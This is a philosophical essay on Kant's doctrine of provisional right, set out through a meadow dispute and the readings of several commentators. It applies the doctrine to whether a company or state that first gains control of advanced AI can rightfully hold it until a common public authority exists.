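# Kant's provisional right and interim control of advanced AI

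## Kant's basic terms and the question about AI control

In the legal philosophy of Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), a provisional right is a claim to something outside oneself that a person makes before any public authority exists to confirm it, and in preparation for one. Kant developed the idea, thinking mostly of land, in the *Doctrine of Right*, the first half of *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), as part of his account of why private property needs a state.

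Kant's idea of provisional right might also apply to control of advanced AI. Suppose one company or state outcompetes the others and comes to hold the most capable AI system in the world. No treaty, parliament or court gave it that position, and no institution exists with authority over everyone concerned that could have done so. When people ask by what right it decides how to train the system, who may use it and for what, it replies that it will hold the system only until such an institution exists, and will then submit to it. This reply could be a commitment that other people ought to take into account, or it could add nothing to the fact that the holder got there first.

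No published work seems to apply Kant directly to the control of advanced AI, so the application here is an inference from his texts and his commentators. "Advanced AI" means systems capable enough that whoever directs them gains large economic, military or political power. The "controller" is the company, state or coalition that in fact decides how such a system is trained, used and shared.

### Right, innate and acquired

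According to Kant's Universal Principle of Right, an action is right if it "can coexist with everyone's freedom" under a law that holds for all alike (6:230). The Kant scholar Helga Varden quotes this modern translation in *Kant on Property*. Scholars cite Kant by volume and page of the Academy edition of his works, so 6:230 is page 230 of volume 6.

"Right" (*Recht*) covers only the part of morality that people may enforce against one another. It concerns how one person's outward conduct affects another's freedom of action, not what people merely wish for or are trying to achieve. In *The Science of Right*, an older English translation of the *Doctrine of Right*, Kant gives the example of a man who buys goods for his business. The question of right is whether the choices of buyer and seller fit together as the choices of two free people, regardless of whether the buyer makes a profit. A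 wrong hinders someone's freedom, so force that stops the wrong hinders a hindrance and is consistent with freedom. Every right in the strict sense therefore carries an authorization to compel.

This already rules out two replies a controller might give. It cannot appeal to its good intentions, because right does not concern motives. Nor can it argue that everyone will gain. Arthur Ripstein (2009), in *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, a chapter of the book behind the now-standard reading of Kant's political theory, points out that nobody may force you into an arrangement merely because it benefits you. A controller that uses its system to cure diseases may be doing something admirable, but that does not show that anyone owes it deference.

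Kant holds that people have only one right by birth, freedom, which he defines as "independence from being constrained by another's choice", so far as this fits with the same freedom for everyone else (6:237). He takes freedom to include being one's own master, being bound by others only to what one could bind them to in return, and being allowed to do anything to others that takes away nothing that is theirs. Kant spells these out so that, in a dispute over an acquired right, the person who rejects the alleged obligation can appeal to them.

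An acquired right, by contrast, requires some act to establish it. In Kant's example, anyone who wrenches an apple out of my hand wrongs me whether or not I own it, because they interfere with my body. If I have put the apple down and walked off, taking it wrongs me only if it is mine, and innate right alone cannot make it mine. Guards at the door of a data centre are roughly in the position of the person holding the apple. But the controller also wants rivals, governments and users to respect its decisions about the system even where it could not physically stop them from violating those decisions, and for that it would need an acquired right.

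### Whose will can bind

An acquired right puts everybody else under an obligation they did not have before. Kant argues that one person cannot create such an obligation alone, because a unilateral will, meaning the choice of a single party, cannot serve as a law for everyone (6:256). The same goes for two people acting together and for any other partial group (6:263). If the whole world except one man ordered that man to give up a possession, the order would still be one-sided (6:257). A consortium of companies or a bloc of allied states therefore has only a unilateral will. So do even all the outsiders who demand that the controller hand the system over, as long as no institution joins them and the controller under common law.

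Kant holds that only a united will, which he also calls general or omnilateral, can bind everyone. This will is the idea of everyone's will joined in giving law, not a vote or an ancient contract. Ripstein argues that a contract would not help, since it would only raise the question of how its signers could bind people born later. On his reading, the united will works through public institutions, which give everyone the same power to acquire things under a general rule. A person who then fences a field still acts alone, but uses a power that everyone has conferred.

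The philosopher A. John Simmons objects that people impose obligations on each other unilaterally all the time without anyone minding, for example by taking an empty public tennis court, registering a patent, or buying a rare stamp that others were saving up for. Ripstein replies that the court and the patent already presuppose public rules and public offices, and that buying the stamp creates no new obligation. The other collectors already had to leave the stamp alone when the previous owner had it, and they have lost only the hope of buying it. This seems right about the examples, but it will not persuade someone who thinks that a good enough moral reason can bind people without any institution, which is close to what Simmons's side believes. The distinction between disappointing people and putting them under an obligation is still useful for AI. A company only disappoints its rivals when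 it builds a better model and takes their customers, but it claims to put others under an obligation when it tells them they must keep away from a capability or accept its terms for using it.

### A defect of authority

Kant calls a condition without common public law, courts and enforcement a state of nature. It need not be violent, and it can include marriages and households, since Kant contrasts it with civil life, not with social life (6:306). When two parties in this condition dispute a right, nobody is competent to give a verdict with the force of law, so Kant describes it as void of justice rather than unjust (6:312). In the civil condition, common institutions make, apply and enforce law for everyone concerned. Kant holds that whole peoples and states can also be in a state of nature towards each other, so the concept could in principle apply to AI developers who already live under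 some country's law. Whether it does depends on the facts of present competition.

Kant holds that people in a state of nature have a duty to leave it. In the passage quoted in Lorenzo Elijah's Oxford dissertation, *Kantian-Republicanism* (2025), the duty applies "when you cannot avoid living side by side with all others" (6:307), and it requires you to enter a rightful condition with them. Kant remarks that people on an infinite plain could have scattered and never formed a community, but the earth is a globe (6:262). In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he gives the neighbour in a state of nature a choice: enter a common legal order with me, or move out of my vicinity (8:349). A controller of advanced AI may not have the second option, because a system that shifts markets and military balances everywhere affects others wherever its controller goes, which would leave only the common legal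 order.

The duty to enter a civil condition is also enforceable. When two people dispute a possession, each may compel the other to enter one (6:256). Kant says that people who all prefer to stay outside and fight do each other no wrong, yet do wrong "in the highest degree" (6:307–308). Ripstein explains that they do each other no wrong because nobody outside a civil condition has a settled right to external things that could be violated. On his reading, they do wrong by choosing to remain in a condition where nobody can have such a right.

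Kant holds that people must leave the state of nature even if their neighbours are decent, and this is where he differs most from the familiar picture of that state as a dangerous place. However well-disposed people are, he writes, each of them does what seems right in their own eyes, independently of what others think (6:312). Varden gives an example of why this is a problem even among honest people. You build a farm on the western side of a river, I build one on the eastern side, and then we find gold in the river. There are several reasonable ways to draw the boundary. If I enforce mine, you have to live by my judgment instead of a law that holds for both of us. That is a problem even if I am sincere and right, because you have as much standing to judge as I do. A high court can also be mistaken, as Ripstein notes, but its verdict is final because the court has public authority to decide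 for everyone.

Ripstein counts three such defects. One is indeterminacy, as with the boundary in the river. Someone has to decide how general rules about property apply to particular cases. Another is unilateral choice, the problem of one person's act obliging another. The third is the lack of assurance, which remains a problem even if everybody agrees who owns what. If I leave your things alone with no guarantee that you will leave mine alone, I let you treat my means as available for your purposes, and nobody can have a duty of right to allow that. I may trust you, but I am not obliged to presume that you are virtuous.

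Kant's texts do not all support the same view. He also says that people can find in themselves the inclination to play the master over others, and *Toward Perpetual Peace* describes the state of nature as a state of war, or at least of constant threat. In earlier lectures on natural law he even stated the safety view outright, holding that a civil condition would be unnecessary if all people had the same insight into right and the same good will (27:1381). Ripstein treats the lectures as superseded, and the later passage at 6:312 supports him, since Kant there concludes that even well-disposed people need a civil condition. Elijah thinks that only one of the three defects, unilateral choice, should count. No real state could guarantee everyone's possessions against all interference, so if legitimacy depended on full assurance, no state would be legitimate. Elijah's view does not change the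 conclusion about private judgment, because it keeps unilateral choice as a defect.

This reasoning applies fairly directly to AI. Even if the controller's staff were conscientious and had correct views about safe and fair use, they would still be one party deciding for everyone else. Other people might do well to go along with them, out of prudence or trust, but the correctness of those views would not by itself oblige them to.

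Unlike Kant, John Locke argues in his *Second Treatise of Government* that people can own things fully before there is any state, by mixing their labour with what nature provides and leaving "enough, and as good" for others. On Varden's account of Locke, the state of nature lacks written law, unbiased judges and reliable power to enforce. Locke calls these lacks inconveniences, which make property "very unsafe, very unsecure" (§123), but it is still property. Each person may interpret and enforce the law of nature for themselves, and a person who judges correctly enforces a right that already exists. Joining a state is therefore prudent, and refusing is unwise but not unjust. A Lockean controller with a good title could say that it already owns its AI system and that a future public authority will merely protect that ownership. Kant's controller cannot say this, because for Kant private judgment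 cannot bind others even when it is correct.

### Between owner and possessor by force

Unlike Locke, who makes the early holder an owner, Thomas Hobbes makes him only a possessor. Hobbes held that before there is a common power, a thing belongs to whoever can get it, for as long as he can keep it. On this view, a controller's promise to wait for public authority would add nothing to its ability to keep others out.

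Kant describes a status between bare force and ownership. Possession "in anticipation of and preparation for the civil condition" is provisionally rightful, and it becomes conclusive ("peremptory" in some translations) in an actual civil condition (6:257). His argument that such a status is possible starts from the premise that usable things must not stay ownerless forever. Unlike bare force, the status could give others some reason to leave the holder in place for now, or at least give the holder some right to resist people who reject any common settlement. It is plainly less than ownership, because the claim has standing only in anticipation of a public authority, so the holder cannot treat its extent as settled or reject that authority once it is established. If a controller can hold advanced AI in this way at all, holding it "only until one exists" is a condition of having the claim and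 should not be counted as generosity.

Kant discusses a related kind of interim holding in *Toward Perpetual Peace*. Some states had acquired others through inheritance or purchase when public opinion accepted this. Kant prohibits any further acquisition of that kind. The present holders must restore the freedom they took. They may delay so that haste does not defeat the purpose, but they may not postpone it indefinitely (8:347).

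Kant's readers disagree about how much a provisional right adds to mere possession. Ripstein takes it to be a right to keep others off by force, but only while one physically has the thing. Elijah takes it to be weaker, a permission under which the holder wrongs nobody by possessing the thing, but nobody else has a duty to leave it alone. On Elijah's reading, a controller of advanced AI would do no wrong by holding control, but its rivals could keep trying to take its place.

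## How something can be acquired before there is public law

Kant's argument for a status between force and ownership is easiest to follow with an example. Suppose Anna comes to a meadow nobody is using in early spring. She grazes her sheep at the lower end, drives in stakes along the stream and tells passers-by that the meadow is hers. In June she takes the sheep up to higher pasture. While she is away, Bert arrives, mows the upper end and stacks the hay. When Anna returns in September, each claims the meadow. There is no court, and they haven't agreed on a boundary or on a rule for how anyone comes to own a meadow.

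Innate right does not settle this, just as it does not settle the case of the apple that its holder has put down. In July Bert could have mown the whole meadow without touching Anna. If he wronged her by mowing, the meadow must already have been hers in some sense, and Kant has to explain how that is possible.

### Why a meadow can belong to someone

Kant first asks whether anything can belong to a person who is not physically holding it. He answers with the postulate of practical reason with regard to rights: it must be possible for any external thing that people can use to become somebody's (6:246). He argues for this by supposing the opposite. If a law permanently barred anyone from owning meadows, freedom would be "depriving itself of the use of its choice" over things that people could use without wronging anyone. The law would also need a ground, such as a view about what meadows are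 for, and Kant holds that principles of right cannot supply one because they disregard what people want things for.

A ban on ownership would still allow some use, since Anna could graze her sheep while she stood there. The political theorist Vujeva (2025) responds to this objection in *Kant on Provisional Property Rights and the Idea of General Will* by arguing that Kant means use that does not depend on holding the thing. You can eat an apple in your hand, but you can also put it at a distance and shoot at it with a crossbow. Anna might want to rest the grass for a season, or sow in spring and come back in autumn, and she can do neither if her claim lapses whenever she walks away.

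This helps, but Vujeva also concedes, following Burkhard Tuschling, that a law limiting everybody to what they physically hold would be a consistent law of freedom too. It would treat everyone alike and let them choose their own purposes. He prefers property because it gives people more scope to act and can be made compatible with everyone's innate right. That is a reasonable preference, but Kant seems to promise that rejecting the postulate leads to a contradiction, and someone willing to accept a narrower freedom, equal for all, could reject it without contradicting themselves.

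Kant also calls the postulate a permissive law, which lets people put others under a new obligation because they took possession of a thing first (6:247). Many commentators take this to be a temporary exception, meaning that claiming things on one's own initiative is wrong but tolerated so that people can leave the state of nature. Vujeva objects that a universal law has no exceptions, so if it prohibited such claims, property would be impossible. He prefers to read the permissive law as conferring a power, much as the law of wills gives people the power to leave their belongings to others. On his reading, Anna used a power that Bert also has, whereas the exception reading implies that she did something that needs excusing.

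Ripstein points out in *Three Defects in the State of Nature* that the postulate also rules out requiring Anna to get everyone's consent before she takes anything, because her use of the meadow would then depend on the wishes of every other person. But the postulate establishes only that the meadow can belong to someone, and that Anna, Bert and everyone else are equally eligible to own it, regardless of who needs it more or would farm it better, so it does not by itself give Anna the meadow.

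### What Anna's claim does to Bert

Like any acquired right, Anna's claim would put everyone else under a new obligation (6:255), so a right to a thing is a right against other people. Tan (2025) remarks in *What is Provisional Possession?* that things have no will and cannot owe their owner anything.

Ripstein contrasts acquiring something with simply moving about. If Anna walks to the far corner of the meadow, Bert cannot stand in that corner, but he already had a duty not to shove her, and her walk only changes where that duty applies. If she claims the meadow and then leaves for the summer, she says that he must keep off grass nobody is standing on, which would be a new duty. Kant adds that she also takes on a duty, because in making her claim she acknowledges that she must leave alone what is externally Bert's (6:255). So she already appeals to a rule for both of them. But she cannot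 make it a law for Bert by her own choice, since a unilateral will cannot bind others (6:256, 6:263).

A follower of Locke might say that Bert has nothing to complain about if there is an equally good meadow in the next valley. Ripstein answers that the other meadow makes Bert's obligation lighter but doesn't explain how Anna could impose it. Bert may be no worse off, but another person has still decided what he must do.

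Kant cannot avoid the difficulty by requiring agreement, either. If people could acquire things only by agreement with an earlier owner, there could have been no first owner. Original acquisition, which does not derive from an earlier owner, has to begin with one person acting alone (6:258–259). So Kant needs an act that Anna performs by herself but that does not rest only on her will.

Kant divides original acquisition into three elements (6:258–259). In apprehension, someone takes control of a thing that belongs to nobody. In declaration, they give a sign that they have it and mean to exclude others. Appropriation is the act of a general will "in idea", which binds everyone to agree with the taker's choice. Anna can take and declare with her sheep and her stakes, but she cannot carry out appropriation alone, and that is the element that would bind Bert.

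### Common possession and the united will

Kant introduces the idea of original possession in common to explain how a general will could be involved in acquisition before there is any state. Nobody chooses to be born, and everyone has a right to be wherever nature or chance has put them (6:262). Because the earth is a globe, all its places are connected, and each person may be anywhere that someone else is not. Ripstein calls this possession "disjunctive" to distinguish it from joint ownership, such as a village might have over its common.

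Hugo Grotius and Samuel Pufendorf, two seventeenth-century natural lawyers, argued instead that people once held the earth in common and later agreed to divide it. Kant objects that such a community would have had to come from a contract by which everyone pooled their private holdings, and that the contract would need historical proof (6:251). In his own account, common possession follows from innate right and the fact that people have bodies and live on a globe, rather than from a historical event.

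Before anyone claims the meadow, Bert may walk across it or cut grass where nobody else is cutting. Anna's claim would take that away, so she needs a justification that holds for him too. Kant looks for it in the united choice of everyone who shares possession of the earth, because only that could oblige Bert to keep off (6:261).

Kant's argument that everyone's united choice would favour dividing up the land is short and difficult (6:267). On Vujeva's reconstruction, everyone necessarily has a will to use the land, and as long as it is undivided, this will extends to all of it. I have to grant other people the same will. We cannot all have the whole earth at our disposal, so none of us can consistently will to use land in this way without also willing some law that assigns particular parts to particular people. The argument does not assume that people are greedy or that Anna and Bert would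 fight. They might share the grass amicably and still have claims that cannot both hold.

This is what Kant means by an a priori united will. Bert never voted for the division of land, but he is committed to it because he cannot claim any land for his own use without relying on a law of that kind. Taking possession of land is a private act, but Kant says the taker does not act only on his own authority. He also relies on the common possession of the earth and on the general will that corresponds to it (6:250). Kant calls the physical taking, based on this common possession, the empirical title of acquisition, and he says the rational title lies in the idea of a will of all united a priori (6:264).

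The argument is weakest where it moves from "everyone must will some division" to "everyone must accept that Anna has begun to acquire this meadow". Kant relies here on priority in time, holding that taking possession fits with everyone's freedom only if it is the first taking (6:263). Vujeva defends this by arguing that being first is the only criterion that ignores people's needs, privileges and strength. That is formally true, but strong and well-equipped people tend to arrive first, so the rule can still reward strength in practice. The problem is worse where getting there first takes enormous resources, as it does with advanced AI.

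Ripstein raises a more basic doubt, which is that people who each have only a right to be somewhere cannot, considered separately, authorise anything or bind anyone. If he is right, common possession explains why Anna's claim needs authorisation but cannot yet provide it.

### What remains unsettled in the meadow

Even if the a priori will authorises Anna's claim, Kant does not think she owns the meadow. She could acquire it conclusively only in a civil condition, where the will of all is "actually united for giving law" (6:264). Until then she has physical possession and a rightful presumption that this will become rightful possession (6:257).

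Vujeva identifies two differences between the a priori will and an actual one. First, the a priori will is the will of all humanity, because everyone possesses the earth in common, while an actual will so far belongs only to the members of a particular state. Second, the a priori will requires that there be property but doesn't choose a particular system, which an actual legislature has to do. Because of the first difference, a state's own territory and property law remain provisional to some degree until a worldwide institution exists.

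In the meadow, Kant's argument so far establishes that the land can belong to someone, that neither Anna nor Bert gets it by being needier or stronger, and that taking it first and giving a sign of this counts as the beginning of acquisition. It leaves a good deal open:

- Did Anna take control of the meadow at all? Ripstein observes that there is no straightforward account of what it is to control a piece of land. Grazing sheep might be enough, or she might have had to fence it or live there. Kant himself says that people may take as much land as they can defend (6:265), which would not help Anna much in July.
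- How much did she take? Her stakes mark only the side along the stream. Bert may have been first at the upper end, if her claim never reached that far. Kant regards the question of how much, and what kind of thing, one can originally acquire as the hardest of all to solve (6:266).
- Did she mean to own the meadow or only to graze it for a season? Stakes could be a sign of either.
- How long can she stay away? Perhaps a summer does not end her claim but three years would.
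- What would owning it amount to? Vujeva thinks that the a priori will is compatible with systems ranging from collective ownership to individual property. A later authority could make the meadow a common pasture and give both of them grazing rights.
- Whose answer to these questions counts, if Anna and Bert answer them differently?

More information would not close most of these gaps. Even with a diary of every hour that Anna spent in the meadow, the two of them could still disagree about whether those hours added up to taking it. Agreeing on a boundary might keep the peace between them, but it would not close the gaps for everyone, because someone who came along next year would face a claim by two people instead of one.

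### Why Kant needs provisional claims

Kant holds that someone can have a provisional claim to the meadow before there is a court, because otherwise there would be no reason to have the court. If external things were not even provisionally anyone's, he writes, there would be no duties of right about them, "and therefore no command to leave the state of nature" (6:313). If Anna's claim had no standing, Bert's mowing would raise no question of right as long as he didn't touch Anna herself, and the two could go on using the same grass indefinitely without owing each other a common judge. If she does have a provisional claim, there is a question between them about what is whose, and neither has the authority to answer it.

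Property may not be the only reason to leave the state of nature. Tan notes that innate right also lacks full security there, which would give Anna and Bert a reason to set up a court even if neither wanted a meadow. Kant's remark at 6:313 is more convincing if it concerns only duties about external things.

Kant's account also appears circular. People have a duty to found a state because they have rightful claims that need settling, but their claims are rightful only with a view to founding a state. Whether this is a problem depends on what makes a provisional claim valid.

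### Where the claim gets its validity

Hasan (2018), in *The provisionality of property rights in Kant's Doctrine of Right*, argues that a property claim made in the state of nature has some standing because a common authority could confirm it later. The claim anticipates a civil condition in which the authority to make such claims is no longer one-sided. Hasan holds that making the claim wrongs nobody, but he rejects the view that it is already rightful and lacks only security. An advantage of his reading is that nobody has to explain how a general will can exist before there are any institutions.

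Vujeva agrees with much of this but thinks it leaves out half of Kant's explanation. The state of nature must already contain some difference between a rightful claim and an arbitrary act such as enslaving someone. Hasan could probably account for that example, since no civil condition could confirm slavery. The passages about common possession are harder for him to explain. At 6:250 and 6:261 Kant bases the taker's act on a united will that corresponds to the common possession of the earth, which people have before there is any state. Vujeva concludes that this original will is the immediate source of validity. It authorises Anna to claim the meadow, but only the actual will of a civil condition can give her a right to it.

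Tan is sceptical of any united will in the state of nature. Responding to an earlier proposal by James Messina, he argues that people who recognise each other's claims do not thereby gain authority to impose obligations on everybody. If there were some other, weaker kind of united will, one would have to explain how it relates to the kind that can bind. Vujeva can answer part of this. He does not say that the original will obliges others to treat the meadow as Anna's property, only that it makes her claim rightful and gives them a duty to enter a civil condition with her. (Whether they must also leave the meadow alone in the meantime is a further dispute.)

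Tan looks instead to a neglected passage in which Kant distinguishes holding a thing from having it (6:252–253). Holding depends on where a person is and when. The concept of having leaves out space and time and includes only the thought of an object, distinct from oneself, that is under one's control. Kant calls this a pure concept of the understanding. In Tan's example, a woman who merely sits on a gold nugget has not claimed it. If she is the first to claim it, she begins to possess it in a sense that matters for right. When she then moves to sit beside it, she no longer holds it, but she still has it. If the case later comes to court, she can point to a sign she left on the nugget, and Tan thinks the judge should decide for her. By the same reasoning, Anna still had the meadow while she was in the high pasture.

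Tan acknowledges that no passage in Kant expressly identifies this kind of having with provisional possession. Vujeva's objection seems more serious. The concept lets us think of Anna as having a meadow she is not standing in, but it gives Bert no reason to accept that she has it, even if he understands what she means. Tan himself relies on the postulate to explain why being first matters. His proposal explains how a claim can survive its owner's absence more persuasively than it explains where the claim's validity comes from.

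The dispute affects what a later authority may do with the meadow. Tan holds that the civil condition must respect possession of this kind, so a judge would start from the evidence of who came first. Vujeva holds that the original will limits the legislature only loosely. The legislature must allow some form of property and may not bar anyone from acquiring it, but it could still turn the meadow into a common pasture.

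It also affects whether Anna's claim stands when no common authority is in prospect. On Hasan's reading, her claim would seem to lose its basis if such an authority were impossible, but not if it were merely slow to arrive. On Vujeva's reading, the original will authorises her before a civil condition is in prospect, and her claim helps create that prospect.

None of these three authors writes about AI, but their readings imply different requirements for a controller. Under Hasan's reading, the controller would have to hold the system in a form that a common authority could later confirm, change or take over. Under Vujeva's, it would also have to show that everyone is committed to someone having exclusive control of such a system, just as everyone who claims land is committed to dividing it. That looks much harder to show, because people cannot all have the whole earth at their disposal,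 but many can use an AI system at once without accepting that any one company or state should decide alone how it works.

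## Whether others must respect a provisional claim

Even if Anna's claim to the meadow is valid, Bert may have done nothing wrong when he mowed the upper end in July. Two people walking towards the last free seat on a train are each permitted to take it, and neither has to leave it for the other. Similarly, Anna could be permitted to make her claim and Bert to disregard it. Her claim could also be a wrong to Bert that he has to put up with for now, much as Kant let states temporarily keep other states that they should never have acquired (8:347).

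Does Anna wrong other people by claiming the meadow, and does her claim put them under a duty to leave it alone? In *The Force and the Place of Provisional Property in Kant's Doctrine of Right* (*Kantian Review*, July 2026), Alex Ding Zhang sorts the commentators by their answers to these two questions, and every combination of yes and no has defenders.

### Four combinations of answers

The legal scholars Sharon Byrd and Joachim Hruschka hold that Anna wrongs nobody and that Bert must keep off the meadow. As Vujeva describes their view, the united will that exists before there is any state already recognises individual ownership, so the meadow is Anna's in June. She lacks only security, which a state would provide through a court and police without changing what is hers. This reading brings Kant close to Locke, and Varden calls it a "libertarian" interpretation, on which the state does little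 more than enforce rights people already had.

Ripstein (2009), in *Force and Freedom*, starts from the problem that anyone who makes, applies or enforces a law is making a choice, and their power to do so has to be consistent with the freedom of the people it binds. Zhang reads Ripstein and Varden as holding that Anna's claim cannot oblige Bert because she wrongs him by imposing her choice on him. Varden gives the example of ten people who arrive on an island with ten coconuts. Locke's rule about leaving enough for others seems to give them one each, but the coconuts differ in size and sweetness, so the rule doesn't settle which one is mine. If I enforce my own answer, I subject the other nine people to my preferences.

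The Kant scholars Reinhard Brandt and Katrin Flikschuh and the political theorist Lea Ypi answer yes to both questions. They take Kant's permissive law to be a temporary exception. Anna has no authority to impose on Bert, but he has to accept the imposition for now, because people must start claiming things if they are ever to establish a common authority over who owns what.

Stone and Hasan (2022), in *What Is Provisional Right?*, answer no to both. They argue that provisional right is "not a special kind of right". The word "provisional" marks an action as incomplete because public authorisation is missing. Someone halfway across a road is partway through an ordinary crossing, and Anna is likewise partway through an acquisition that only a state can finish. They think Kant discusses the unfinished case as one step in an explanation that moves from what it is to have something, to what it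 is to acquire it, and so towards the moral basis of public law. As Vujeva reports their view, the concept of provisional right does not itself apply to people's legal relations, but helps to explain another concept that does.

| Commentators | Does the claim wrong others? | Does it put others under a duty? |
|---|---|---|
| Byrd and Hruschka | No | Yes |
| Ripstein, Varden | Yes | No |
| Brandt, Flikschuh, Ypi | Yes, but a permissive law tolerates it | Yes |
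| Stone and Hasan | No | No |
| Zhang | No | Yes, if they refuse public settlement |

Elijah reads provisional right as a mere permission to hold the thing, so he belongs in the same row as Stone and Hasan. But he thinks people in a state of nature really have this permission, and he doesn't treat it as a stage in an explanation.

### Making a claim and enforcing it

Hasan's earlier paper, *The provisionality of property rights in Kant's Doctrine of Right*, contrasts its own view with a "strong" one on which making a property claim in the state of nature wrongs others. Vujeva thinks this contrast misdescribes Flikschuh and Ripstein. Flikschuh regards such a claim as initially a transgression against other people's freedom, but she also calls the act "provisionally just", and in later work she treats such claims as morally valid. Ripstein also accepts that Anna has a valid claim. On Vujeva's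 reading, both deny only that Anna has the authority to enforce it.

The same complaint applies to Zhang's classification, on which both authors hold that making such a claim is wrong, although for Flikschuh a permissive law tolerates the wrong. The complaint seems right about Ripstein. According to Brecher's *Kant on Permissive Law*, Ripstein accepts Hruschka's view that the permissive law gives people a legal power, and it would be odd if people did wrong merely by using a power that the law of reason gives them. The complaint also seems right about Varden, at least in *Kant on Property*, where she says that people in the state of nature can take control of a thing and mark it as theirs, and that the trouble starts when they enforce the boundary. A better entry for both would be that Anna may make her claim but wrongs Bert if she uses force to uphold it.

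Vujeva considers this separation of the claim from its enforcement the main mistake in their reading, because Kant says that a person who is ready for a civil condition "resists with right" those who are not (6:257). But his own view has a similar difficulty. He says that Anna's claim obliges Bert only to enter a civil condition with her, not to recognise the meadow as hers, yet he also says that she may defend the claim by force. In Kant's theory, force is rightful when it stops a wrong. If Bert does no wrong by mowing, it is unclear what wrong Anna's force would stop.

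Vujeva could answer that Anna is resisting Bert's refusal to enter a civil condition, and he quotes a similar point from Hasan's earlier paper, that I may still defend my claim if others shirk their duty to enter. But then Anna's right to resist depends on Bert's refusal, so she would have no such right if he were willing to take the dispute to a court.

### What a permissive law does

The view that Anna's claim is a tolerated wrong depends on a particular understanding of permissive law. As Brecher summarises Brandt, such a law provisionally lets people use force in place of right, and in some sense even contrary to it, and prevents others from enforcing their rightful claims against those who do. On Ypi's account, an act may conflict with right today and still be justified because nothing else would bring about a condition in which right is possible, but it may no longer be justified once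 another route is open.

Kant gives this reading some support. In lectures from a few years before the *Doctrine of Right*, he held that a state can arise only through force, and that natural law therefore permits that force. Brecher replies that even there Kant permits force only to establish right, so using it this way is allowed, rather than forbidden but tolerated.

Alice Pinheiro Walla makes a more general objection in her 2026 account of permissive law, which appears in the same volume as Brecher's. If a permissive law excuses a wrong because of what the wrong will lead to, Kant is permitting violations of right for the sake of right, which sounds like judging acts by their results. She agrees with the Kant scholar Bernd Ludwig that by the time Kant wrote the *Doctrine of Right*, he had dropped the idea that violence must come before right. Permissive laws in *Toward Perpetual Peace*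 do let rulers postpone reforms that would do damage if they came too soon, but she thinks commentators have wrongly applied this transitional allowance to property.

Like Vujeva, Pinheiro Walla follows Hruschka in taking the permissive law of property to confer a power, which lets me put other people under an obligation by an act such as driving stakes into an unowned meadow. Without that law, driving in the stakes would have no more legal effect than touching the tip of my nose, which no law commands or forbids and which changes nobody else's duties. She thinks Kant's argument for the postulate already commits him to such a law.

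On this account, "provisional" describes how settled a right is and has little to do with how long it lasts. Anna's right is provisional because Bert can still contest it and nobody can settle the dispute. The corresponding duty need not be provisional. In Pinheiro Walla's example, two people agree on a sale in the state of nature. The seller owes the goods, even though the buyer has no court in which to demand them and can only hope for delivery or try to enforce the agreement without authority.

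The sale is an easier case than the meadow because the seller agreed to it, while Bert agreed to nothing. Pinheiro Walla also holds that people can bind others to respect their possessions only under conditions that the state of nature lacks. This is hard to reconcile with a law that already gives Anna the power to bind Bert. Pinheiro Walla may mean that Bert owes Anna something, but that Anna has no authority to determine what it is or to enforce it. If so, her view is closer to Ripstein's than the language of powers suggests.

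Brecher agrees with her that nobody commits a wrong by acting under a permissive law, but disagrees that the act would be indifferent without that law. He considers a permissive law a kind of prohibition that includes the conditions under which it does not apply. A rough parallel is the law against driving without a licence, under which a licensed driver commits no offence for the police to overlook. If innate right were the only right, Anna would wrong Bert by keeping him off grass she is not standing on. The permissive law allows her to do so if she took the land in conformity with the idea of a general will and is willing not to resist the establishment of a civil condition. The permission ends once the civil condition is established. Until then, others may not interfere while she meets these requirements.

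Brecher and Hruschka disagree partly over how to translate *nicht allemal*. In the introduction to *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant writes that a permissive law, if there are any, would *nicht allemal* concern an indifferent action, since no special law would be needed for that (6:223). Hruschka takes the phrase to mean "not always", which leaves room for permissive laws about some indifferent actions. Brecher takes it to mean "not in any case". Kant's reason fits Brecher's translation better, because if indifferent actions need no special law, a permissive law for some of them would be pointless.

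Brecher's account also fits Kant's discussion of land, which sets explicit limits on the permission. If Anna stopped keeping within those limits, her claim would presumably just lose its effect on Pinheiro Walla's account, whereas on Brecher's she would wrong Bert by continuing to assert it. Both accounts count against the view that provisional claims are tolerated wrongs, and both can explain without it how a claim could oblige others.

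### Passages in favour of a duty

At 6:267, Kant comes closest to saying that Bert must respect Anna's claim. He writes that before the civil condition exists, but with a view to it, people have a duty to follow the principle of external acquisition. He adds that the will has a capacity to bind everyone to recognise an act of taking possession as valid, "even though it is only unilateral". This is difficult to read as a bare permission for Anna. On the same page, however, he says that the "favour" the law shows the first taker lasts only until others are willing to establish a civil condition. As long as they oppose doing so, her acquisition has all the effects of a rightful one.

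The passage at 6:257 concerns a conflict between someone who is ready for a civil condition and people who are not. Kant grants that the ready person's will is unilateral, like the will of those who tell her to give the thing up. Her only advantage is that her possession is compatible with establishing a civil condition. That she may defend her possession does not by itself show that others must respect it, just as a boxer's permission to defend himself does not oblige his opponent to stop punching. Zhang reports that the philosopher Christine Korsgaard concludes that people in the state of nature are as free to infringe a provisional holding as the holder is to protect it. Zhang answers that Kant gives the advantage only to the person who is ready. If both sides had the same licence, it would make no difference which of them was ready.

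At 6:251 Kant says that merely holding land is already a right to a thing, and that anyone who interferes with the first occupant's use of it does an injury. This protects Anna in May, while she is standing in the meadow with her sheep, but innate right already protects her then against anyone who would push her aside, so the passage may add little. Zhang argues that physical possession can also include land that a person has left but can still defend. That would cover July only if Anna could have defended the meadow against Bert from the high pasture.

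Kant is more direct in an unpublished draft, where he writes that someone who disturbs the possessor before there is a state "does him a wrong", but does not infringe his property, since the possessor does not yet have any (23:228). The wrong is hindering him from taking the first step towards property rights in general. A draft carries less weight than the published book, but this one explains how Bert could wrong Anna even though she does not own the meadow.

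Anyone who denies that Bert has a duty to Anna can reply that the only wrong here is the general one of staying in the state of nature, but Zhang doubts this. Kant says that a neighbour in the state of nature already injures me by the lawlessness of his condition, even if he does nothing to me (8:349). Someone who also takes what I hold seems to commit a further wrong against me in particular. Zhang compares this with an unjust war, where a state that uses forbidden methods adds another wrong to the wrong of fighting. Besides, Anna's claim might have become a conclusive right, and Bert's interference threatens only her chance of that.

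### Passages against a duty

Kant also writes that I am not obligated to leave other people's external things alone unless everyone else assures me that they will do the same with mine (6:255–256). He concludes that something external can be mine only in a civil condition. Long after introducing provisional possession, he repeats that nobody has to refrain from encroaching on another's possessions without an equal assurance in return (6:307). He adds that people who intend to stay in the state of nature do each other no wrong when they fight (6:307–308).

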